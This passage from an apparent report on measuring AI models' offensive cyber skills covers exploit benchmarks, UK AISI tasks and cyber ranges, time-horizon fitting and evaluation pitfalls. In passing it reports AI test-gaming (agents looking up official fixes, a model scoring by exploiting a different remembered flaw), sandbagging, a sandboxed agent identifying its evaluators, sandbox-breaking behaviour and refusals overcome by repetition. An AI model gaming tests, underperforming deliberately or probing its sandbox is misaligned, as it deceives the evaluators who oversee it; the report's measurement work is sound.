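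Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 flaws. Among the runs it finished, it succeeded in 58% to 91%, depending on the target, and did better than GPT-5.5 on all three targets. The runs it finished were probably the easier ones, so this doesn't show that it would beat GPT-5.5 with more time. But it solved nine SpiderMonkey flaws that GPT-5.5 missed, so a team using both models would solve more flaws than a team using either one alone.

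Deciding whether an agent has triggered the right flaw is surprisingly difficult. An input may crash the program because of some unrelated mistake. CyberGym deals with this by requiring that the repaired version doesn't crash, but the repaired version may still contain a closely related flaw, or may stop with a harmless error. Lee and colleagues ran each input on the faulty version, the repaired version and the latest version. A language model then judged the evidence, and people checked the doubtful cases. Here is how many of the 103 V8 flaws each model would have solved under different rules:

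| Rule | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty version crashes | 58 | 42 | 42 |
| It crashes, and the repaired version exits cleanly | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Judging model with human checks | 49 | 36 | 23 |

Opus scores as well as GPT-5.4 under the first rule and slightly higher under the second, even though GPT-5.4 triggered far more of the intended flaws. The second rule would have rejected 204 of the 464 valid solutions across all models and targets. That rule may work better on CyberGym's own programs, which are simpler to run and grade than a browser engine.

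The result also depends on what the attacker may do beforehand. In an earlier set of Linux runs, the agents had administrator rights. GPT-5.5 triggered 73 flaws that an ordinary user should be able to reach, but 49 of its solutions failed without those rights. When the researchers made ordinary rights part of the task, it triggered 78 of 98. The model could evidently meet the stricter condition but hadn't done so when it didn't have to. (The final runs were offline too, because agents with internet access had looked up the official fixes.)

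OpenAI reports higher SEC-bench Pro scores for its newer models, 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra, but these aren't comparable with the scores in the first table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company used the May 2026 version of the benchmark, which had 183 browser-engine flaws and no Linux tasks, and changed the grading. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 63.1% in OpenAI's test, but it triggered 46% of the browser-engine flaws in the larger version.

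### From a crash to control

Most of these benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead grades 16 capabilities separately. They are grouped into five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice inside the engine.

The benchmark uses 41 known V8 flaws. The agent gets the source code, a short description and the official fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. But V8 runs with all its normal defences on, including a sandbox that limits the damage from a flaw. For each flaw, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit.

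A program rather than a model checks every capability. For example, to test whether an agent can read memory, the program hides a random number and checks whether the agent's code returns it. The number changes each time, so the agent can't pass with a memorised answer.

Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 steps each. The figures are the number of flaws, out of 41, for which a model reached each tier at least once:

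| Model | Reaches the code | Triggers the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside it | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
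| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker models got stuck after triggering the flaw, and the stronger public models got stuck at the sandbox. A test that counted only crashes would have put Mythos Preview moderately ahead of GPT-5.5, with 37 flaws to 27. Failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of steps left, so the 300-step limit doesn't explain most failures.

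The harness made some difference. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.5 ran its own code for one flaw. In a version of the test with reminders to submit partial work and not to stop early, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini's number fell from 16 to 8, and many more of its runs ended early because connections to the model failed.

The models' success also depended on the type of flaw. V8 compiles frequently used JavaScript into machine code while a program runs, and a wrong assumption in this compiler can produce faulty code without causing a crash. None of the public models gained even limited control through these compiler flaws. They got further with WebAssembly flaws in which the engine treats one type of value as another. Lee and Brumley suggest that WebAssembly's small type system lets a model reason through the whole flaw, whereas a compiler flaw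 requires it to follow several rounds of optimisation and their timing. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds, so the difference may disappear as models improve.

ExploitGym tests only the third stage, on a larger scale, with 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. The agent starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results with a two-hour limit and some defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or 17%, and Opus 4.6 in 15. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview broke in by another route. OpenAI later reported 30.3% for Sol and 42.4% for Astra, without a time limit. Even when given a triggering input, these models failed to produce an exploit for most flaws, though some may not allow one.

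On ExploitBench, by contrast, a model has already reached the maximum score. OpenAI reports scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. Each score is the average share of capabilities the model reached per flaw, with full marks for running code, so the scores can't be compared directly with the counts in the table. Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting.

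OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score may be inflated because its training data may have covered these old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but still got full marks by exploiting a different V8 flaw that it recalled.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra succeeded in 39.0% of runs and Sol in 5.5%, or 11.5% when allowed longer runs. Astra's fall from 100% to 39% can't all be due to memory, because the new set also gives no credit for partial progress and includes complete Chrome releases. Some of its flaws may also be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. It is better to compare the two models on the new flaws. Astra did much better than Sol there, but still failed more often than it succeeded.

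### Finding flaws without source code

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents no source code. An agent gets two binaries of the same program, one with a flaw and one with the fix, and neither contains symbols. An attacker who downloads a security update for a closed-source product is in the same position. By comparing the old and new versions, the attacker may be able to work out what the update repaired and then target people who haven't installed it.

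The 100 tasks come from real flaws in 53 open-source projects, and half of the binaries have more than about 2,800 functions. The agent passes the first test if its input triggers the intended flaw in the old version but not in the new one. For the second test, it has to break into a running copy of the old version and retrieve a secret. People then checked the records of successful runs to make sure that the agents hadn't taken a shortcut through the test environment. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off:

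| Agent | Triggers the flaw, % | Working exploit, % | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28.11 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38.34 |

Some of the tasks may be impossible to exploit, but at least one agent succeeded on each of 22 tasks. On those 22, the Claude agent stopped at a crash in 13 cases and the Kimi agent in 17, so much of the gap between crashes and exploits is due to the agents. When the team gave Codex three attempts at each of 20 tasks, its exploitation rate was 12% for a single attempt and 25% for at least one success in three.

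Wijayadi and colleagues also tested how much the repaired binary helped, by withholding it from Codex on 20 tasks:

| | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers the flaw | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Working exploit | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With so few tasks, the difference in exploits could be due to chance, but the difference in triggering is less likely to be. The records also suggest a real difference. In 17 of the 26 successful exploits across all agents, a difference between the two versions led the agent directly to the flaw it exploited. In at least four others, the agent decided that the repaired flaw was too weak to be useful and looked for another.

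Common compiler protections also helped. The team switched them on and rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited. Codex still triggered 15 of the flaws but completed only two exploits. Variation between runs and technical faults in the test probably account for part of that drop, so the protections may be less effective than they appear.

The 88% here is higher than the 82% that GPT-5.5 scored on CyberGym, where agents have the source code, but the comparison doesn't show that source code no longer matters. Although the tasks come from CyberGym, the 88% is from a newer model on a selection of 100 tasks, and the repaired binary is a strong clue. When Codex had only the old binary, its success rate was 55%. A fair test would give one model the same flaws with and without source code and change nothing else.

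Results from reverse engineering also suggest that a model can be good at one of the two skills without being good at the other. Spence and colleagues point out that Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 struggled with SRE-Bench, although both are strong at source-code security.

### Smart contracts as a smaller language

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out digital money. Most are written in Solidity, a language made for smart contracts, and run as bytecode on a virtual machine. Their typical flaws are mistakes in the rules for who may move money and how much, rather than memory errors. This makes them a useful contrast to browser engines and kernels.

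In SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with outside researchers, a model must find a flaw in a smart contract and use it to take money in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after January 1, 2026, when the training data of every model in the test had already ended. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12. It took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

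This test includes the first stage, since the model has to find the flaw itself. But every contract in the test has a flaw, so it doesn't measure how often a model would report one in a sound contract, which matters a good deal to anyone who has to check the reports.

Revenue is also an uneven measure of skill, because a few contracts can account for much of the total. Only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview exploited a contract called Truebit, and only Mythos Preview exploited one called Makina. Cheng and colleagues say revenue differs mostly because no other model exploited every contract. They also estimate that the revenue of Anthropic's best models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. With 12 contracts, one extra success can change that estimate considerably.

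Solidity is specialised but less rare than Befunge-98 or Cangjie, and models can learn from many public contracts and published accounts of earlier attacks. The result is good evidence that exploitation skills extend beyond C and C++ and beyond memory errors, but much weaker evidence about languages that a model has hardly seen.

### New flaws in real software

All the benchmarks so far use known flaws. The strongest evidence of a new discovery is that the software's maintainers accept the report and fix the flaw. The three confirmed cases here are by-products of the SEC-bench Pro experiments. Agents were trying to trigger known flaws, and some of their inputs also broke the latest version of the engine, where those flaws no longer existed.

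| Finding | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in V8 that bypasses its sandbox | Lee and colleagues | fixed; Google paid $20,000 |
| Second flaw in V8 | Lee and colleagues | fixed; no payment |
| Flaw in SpiderMonkey | Lee and colleagues | fixed; somebody else had already reported it |
| Two flaws that Astra used during a test | OpenAI | claimed; OpenAI was still informing the maintainers in September 2026 |

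Lee and colleagues took the first flaw to the third stage and ran code of their choice. They describe this as their own work, so it isn't evidence that an agent can go from discovery to exploit alone. The three findings from thousands of submitted inputs also shouldn't be treated as a discovery rate, because nobody had asked the agents to look for new flaws.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about Astra. In expert-led tests without safeguards, it reports, the model used previously unknown flaws to run code in well-protected browsers, and also wrote exploits that gained higher privileges on well-protected operating systems. Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws found by its Mythos model. Companies have a good reason to withhold the details until a fix is available, since publishing them would help attackers, but until then outsiders have to rely on the companies' own reports. A count of reported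 flaws can also include some that were already known. The SpiderMonkey flaw, for example, was real, but SpiderMonkey's maintainers already knew about it.

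## What do government and company cyber evaluations show?

Governments and AI companies run their own security tests, often before a model is released and with its cyber safeguards switched off. Governments use the results to warn organisations about what attackers may soon be able to do, and companies use them to decide who may use a model and for what. Some of the tasks are kept private, which reduces the risk that models have seen them in training but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

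### The UK institute's narrow tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Its single-skill tests, which it calls "narrow" tasks, require an agent to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden text, as in the hacking-contest puzzles that Benkraouda and colleagues used. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 tasks, which cover reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

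The tasks fall into four tiers, according to the experience a person would typically need. To compare new models with old ones, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down as follows:

| Tier | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
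| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | more than 10 years | 8 |

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. About a year later, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at the hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, Digital Today reports.

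The gap between the top two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, is too small to rank them. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, which would be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If AISI calculated them this way, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Mythos Preview had also scored 73% on AISI's expert tasks a few weeks earlier, and the difference between its two scores is larger than the gap between the two models.

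Epoch AI describes how sceptics used ties like this one to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. But a tie on these tasks doesn't mean the models are equally good at everything, and Mythos Preview was far ahead in Lee and Brumley's browser tests.

GPT-5.5 solved one of the reverse-engineering tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI estimated that a human expert could need about 12 hours. This is a single task, though, and the same model did poorly on the larger programs in SRE-Bench. AISI's published averages are grouped by difficulty, not by skill or programming language, so they don't show whether models are better at reverse engineering than at, say, web exploitation, or whether they do better in some languages than others.

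McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of these tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five attempts succeeded. Newer models had more tasks within reach, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on them. Reach and consistency improved most on the harder tasks.

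By late November 2026, AISI had published no narrow-task scores for closed models newer than GPT-5.5. The suite may have become too easy to be informative, which also causes problems for the other way of reporting its results.

### How a time horizon is fitted

A percentage score depends on how many easy tasks a suite contains. A time horizon instead expresses the result as a task length, measured in human working time. To get these lengths, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

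The next step is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The usual choice is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log2(t / t50)))

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, measured by the time an expert takes to do it. The two unknowns are t50, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the slope b, which determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Fitting means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a penalised version of this fit, which discourages extreme values that a few results could otherwise produce.

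If t equals t50, the logarithm is zero and p is 1/2, as it should be. To find the 80% horizon, t80, one sets p to 0.8. The exponential then has to equal 1/4, because 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Taking natural logarithms gives:

b × log2(t80 / t50) = −ln 4 ≈ −1.386

t80 = t50 × 2^(−1.386 / b)

Suppose a model has a t50 of four hours and a slope of 0.693. The exponent is then −1.386 / 0.693 = −2, so t80 is a quarter of t50, or one hour. With this slope, every doubling of task length halves the odds of success:

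| Task length for an expert | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

A second model with the same t50 but a slope of 1.386 would have an 80% horizon of two hours. It would be more reliable than the first model on short tasks and less reliable on long ones, so neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon alone fully describes a model.

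AISI mostly reports the 80% horizon, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes, which means it would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in the suite. The horizon measures the expert's working time, not the model's. For the best models AISI had tested by mid-2026, raising the cap to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

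### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and about 5.9-fold at the newer one. The newer estimate depends little on any one model, since leaving out a single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

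Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

These results are good evidence that the models beat the trend, but they don't show clearly by how much. Estimating a time horizon requires failures on long tasks, which show the task length at which a model's success rate falls. If there are hardly any failures, a horizon of 15 hours and one of 100 hours can fit the results almost equally well. AISI therefore gives both models very wide upper error bars and leaves open whether they are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. It also has only a few human timings for those six tasks.

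The results also show that the time a human needs for a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a model. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at the hardest tier but almost never failed on the longest tasks. Unless the two analyses used different tasks, most of its failures were on tasks that an expert would finish in less than eight hours.

Two other sources give similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software-engineering results of METR, a research non-profit, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. The agreement makes it less likely that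 the growth is a quirk of AISI's tasks, though all three use the same basic method and many of the same models.

### A whole network

Attackers rarely stop after exploiting one flaw in a company's network. They use what they find on one computer to get into the next. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether agents can do this. It has about 20 computers in four sub-networks, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

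On the network, the agent has to decide what to try next, remember what it found hours earlier, and recover from dead ends, which single tasks mostly don't test. Small error rates also compound. If a model got each step right 95% of the time and could never retry, it would complete all 32 steps in about 19% of runs (0.95^32). To complete 60% of runs, it would need to get each step right 98.4% of the time. Agents can retry, so their success depends heavily on whether they notice that something has gone wrong.

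Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. The figures come from AISI and from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with AISI's American counterpart:

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
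| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | none reported | 11 |

(Digital Today gives two complete runs for GPT-5.5. AISI's later post gives three.)

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had also finished, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The later of the two Mythos Preview versions completed twice as many runs as the earlier one, so a model's name doesn't fully identify what a laboratory tested.

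A model that stalls halfway may lack a particular security skill or be unable to keep a long plan going. AISI points out that the step counts can't show which. Mythos Preview's first attempts at a second range, "Cooling Tower", are similarly hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure revealed nothing about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

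Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network because nobody defends them, agents are not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the goal.

### A network with no planted route

AISI's next range, "Zero Energy", removed the last of these advantages and some of the others. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual computers. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The agent begins with a network connection but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

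The institute spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The first models it tried did. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1, both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The figures for time and cost come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

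| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | never solved | – | – |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the five hours cited in several headlines was the model's fastest run out of 12 attempts. Succeeding in all 12 shows that the result wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row.

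How the models worked is more relevant to unfamiliar software than the score. They formed hypotheses about services they had no instructions for attacking, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on network protocols, operating-system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this kind of research in its earlier ranges. An agent has to do similar work with an undocumented language, although Windows and its protocols are among the most thoroughly documented systems.

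The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a statement about the models, which might do better with a larger budget or a better harness. It would be wrong to read it as a minimum for attacks on real companies, because several features of the test made the agents' job easier:

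- No people or AI systems were watching the network or responding to the attack.
- One of Windows' main protections for passwords was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services.

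The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the range. Until then, the result doesn't show how OpenAI's models compare with Anthropic's.

### From test results to risk levels

The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, defines two levels of cyber ability. A model is "High" if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A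 High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

In *Path to Astra*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Neither description of that level is a test score, so the decision requires judgement. Astra's ExploitBench result adds little evidence because those flaws were already public. The expert-led browser tests, in which OpenAI says Astra used previously unknown flaws, are much closer to the first description. Three months later, Zero Energy added independent evidence on the second description, since the agents had a goal but no instructions for reaching it. However, the target was a simulation, and both descriptions concern attacks that would work in the real world.

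Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses the company's Responsible Scaling Policy to assign levels for chemical and biological weapons and to assess AI research ability and alignment risk. It reports the cyber tests under a separate heading. The cyber results mainly affect which requests the company's filters block and which customers can have the filters relaxed.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks risky security work, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it covers, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic therefore chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. Fable 5.1 still lets all users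 look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Opus 5.5's system card. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, and released it with filters. These enforce the same policy as the filters on Opus 5, with a temporary extra margin against attempts to get around them. Access therefore depends on Anthropic's confidence in the filters as well as on what the model can do.

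The companies ask different questions when they assign these labels, so the labels alone don't show that Astra is dangerous and Opus 5.5 is not. The two models had similar results in Spence and colleagues' reverse-engineering tests without safeguards, but that doesn't mean Opus 5.5 would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical.

Anthropic's newest release, version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, came out on November 9, 2026. One of its tests, CVE Rediscovery, measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because all of the vulnerabilities were already public, a model might recall some instead of discovering them.

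Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its best model for security engineering, but Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that, according to a footnote, the model is roughly level with Opus 5.5 on the company's other cyber tests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence of progress at finding new flaws. One of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1 in successive searches of the code, though he gave no counts and Mozilla works closely with Anthropic.

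Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 did in early testing. Anthropic says that the safeguards are just as robust.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but wants the company to state which result would have changed them. His examples concern biology and AI research, but the same question applies to OpenAI's cyber levels, which refer to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number.

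### How far behind open-weight models are

Filters and vetting work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can't withdraw it. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open models take to catch up with closed ones.

AISI measures this lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates:

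| Open model | Narrow tasks: similar to | Lag | "The Last Ones": similar to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open models now lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2's results fit this estimate. DeepSeek's model lags by more than seven months on the network range, where it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best at security. AISI treats the network range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such ranges.

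If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can. That estimate assumes steady progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke the trend after the closed models in the table came out, and AISI says it can't predict from its comparison whether open models will make the same jump.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, lags the most capable models by much more in some skills than in others, which a single figure for the lag would hide. It completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs, a little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. Its average of 17 steps was closer to that of Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. The gap was wider at exploitation. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American test, compared with 24%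 for GLM-5.2, but it never got as far as running its own code. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally, mainly in reverse engineering, and repeating the request overcame these refusals.

Open models can also be much cheaper to run. At list prices, a full run on the network range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on narrow tasks that both solved every time. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford many more attempts with an open model, but this helps only if the model can solve the task at all.

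## When do test scores mislead?

A test score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Some conditions hide abilities a model has. Others let it score without those abilities, or give it help it wouldn't get against a real target.

### Stopping an agent too early

Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, steps or hours, which limits costs and makes results easier to compare. If the agent was still making progress when it was stopped, its score understates what it can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests with much higher limits. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security firm Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

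Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

s(T) ≈ s(T0) + g × log2(T / T0)

Here s(T) is the success rate with a budget of T tokens, T0 is a smaller budget, and g is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is an increase of 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that a further 100 million. (The formula has to fail eventually, because success rates stop at 100%.)

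A single run was fairly cheap, averaging about $10 and always costing less than $60, but repeated runs add up. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50. The cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed, and it rises again when the budget is very large, because much of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The most economical budget is the one with the lowest cost per success, but a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay far more than that.

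A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks and found that even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed more of them on tasks that take people longer. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. No model completed the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

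Small token budgets can also understate progress between models, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's 80% time horizon grew about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, the doubling time would fall to about three months.

More tokens don't help equally everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five public tests outside security, with budgets well above the usual ones. The last column shows the average gain over the usual budget, or over the highest usual budget where practice varies:

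| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

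The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Token budgets still matter for programming, even though the gains on the two programming tests were small. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two tests by about 25%. Evaluators who allow 7 or 16 million tokens already get most of that gain, but those at the low end of the usual range do not.

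### Weak tools, refusals and deliberate failure

A weak harness also makes scores too low. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best outside harnesses in late 2024 raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model in a simple harness. The gap has since narrowed, though possibly only because the benchmark was running out of hard tasks. The effect may be much larger in unfamiliar languages. The number of problems GPT-5.4 solved in esoteric languages rose from 16 to 319, though its tools were not the only change.

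Refusals lower a score if the evaluator counts them as failures. If the evaluator leaves them out, the score describes only the tasks the model agreed to do, as with GPT-6 Astra's 82.3% on SRE-Bench. Faulty tools cause the same problem. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both refusals and tool faults in a review of 6,390 records of test runs. A table of average scores would show these as ordinary failures.

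A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when instructed to, but by December 2025 it had no evidence of a model doing so unprompted. To do so, a model would probably need to recognise that it was being tested, which no longer seems difficult. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, a sandboxed agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. METR (2026) also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

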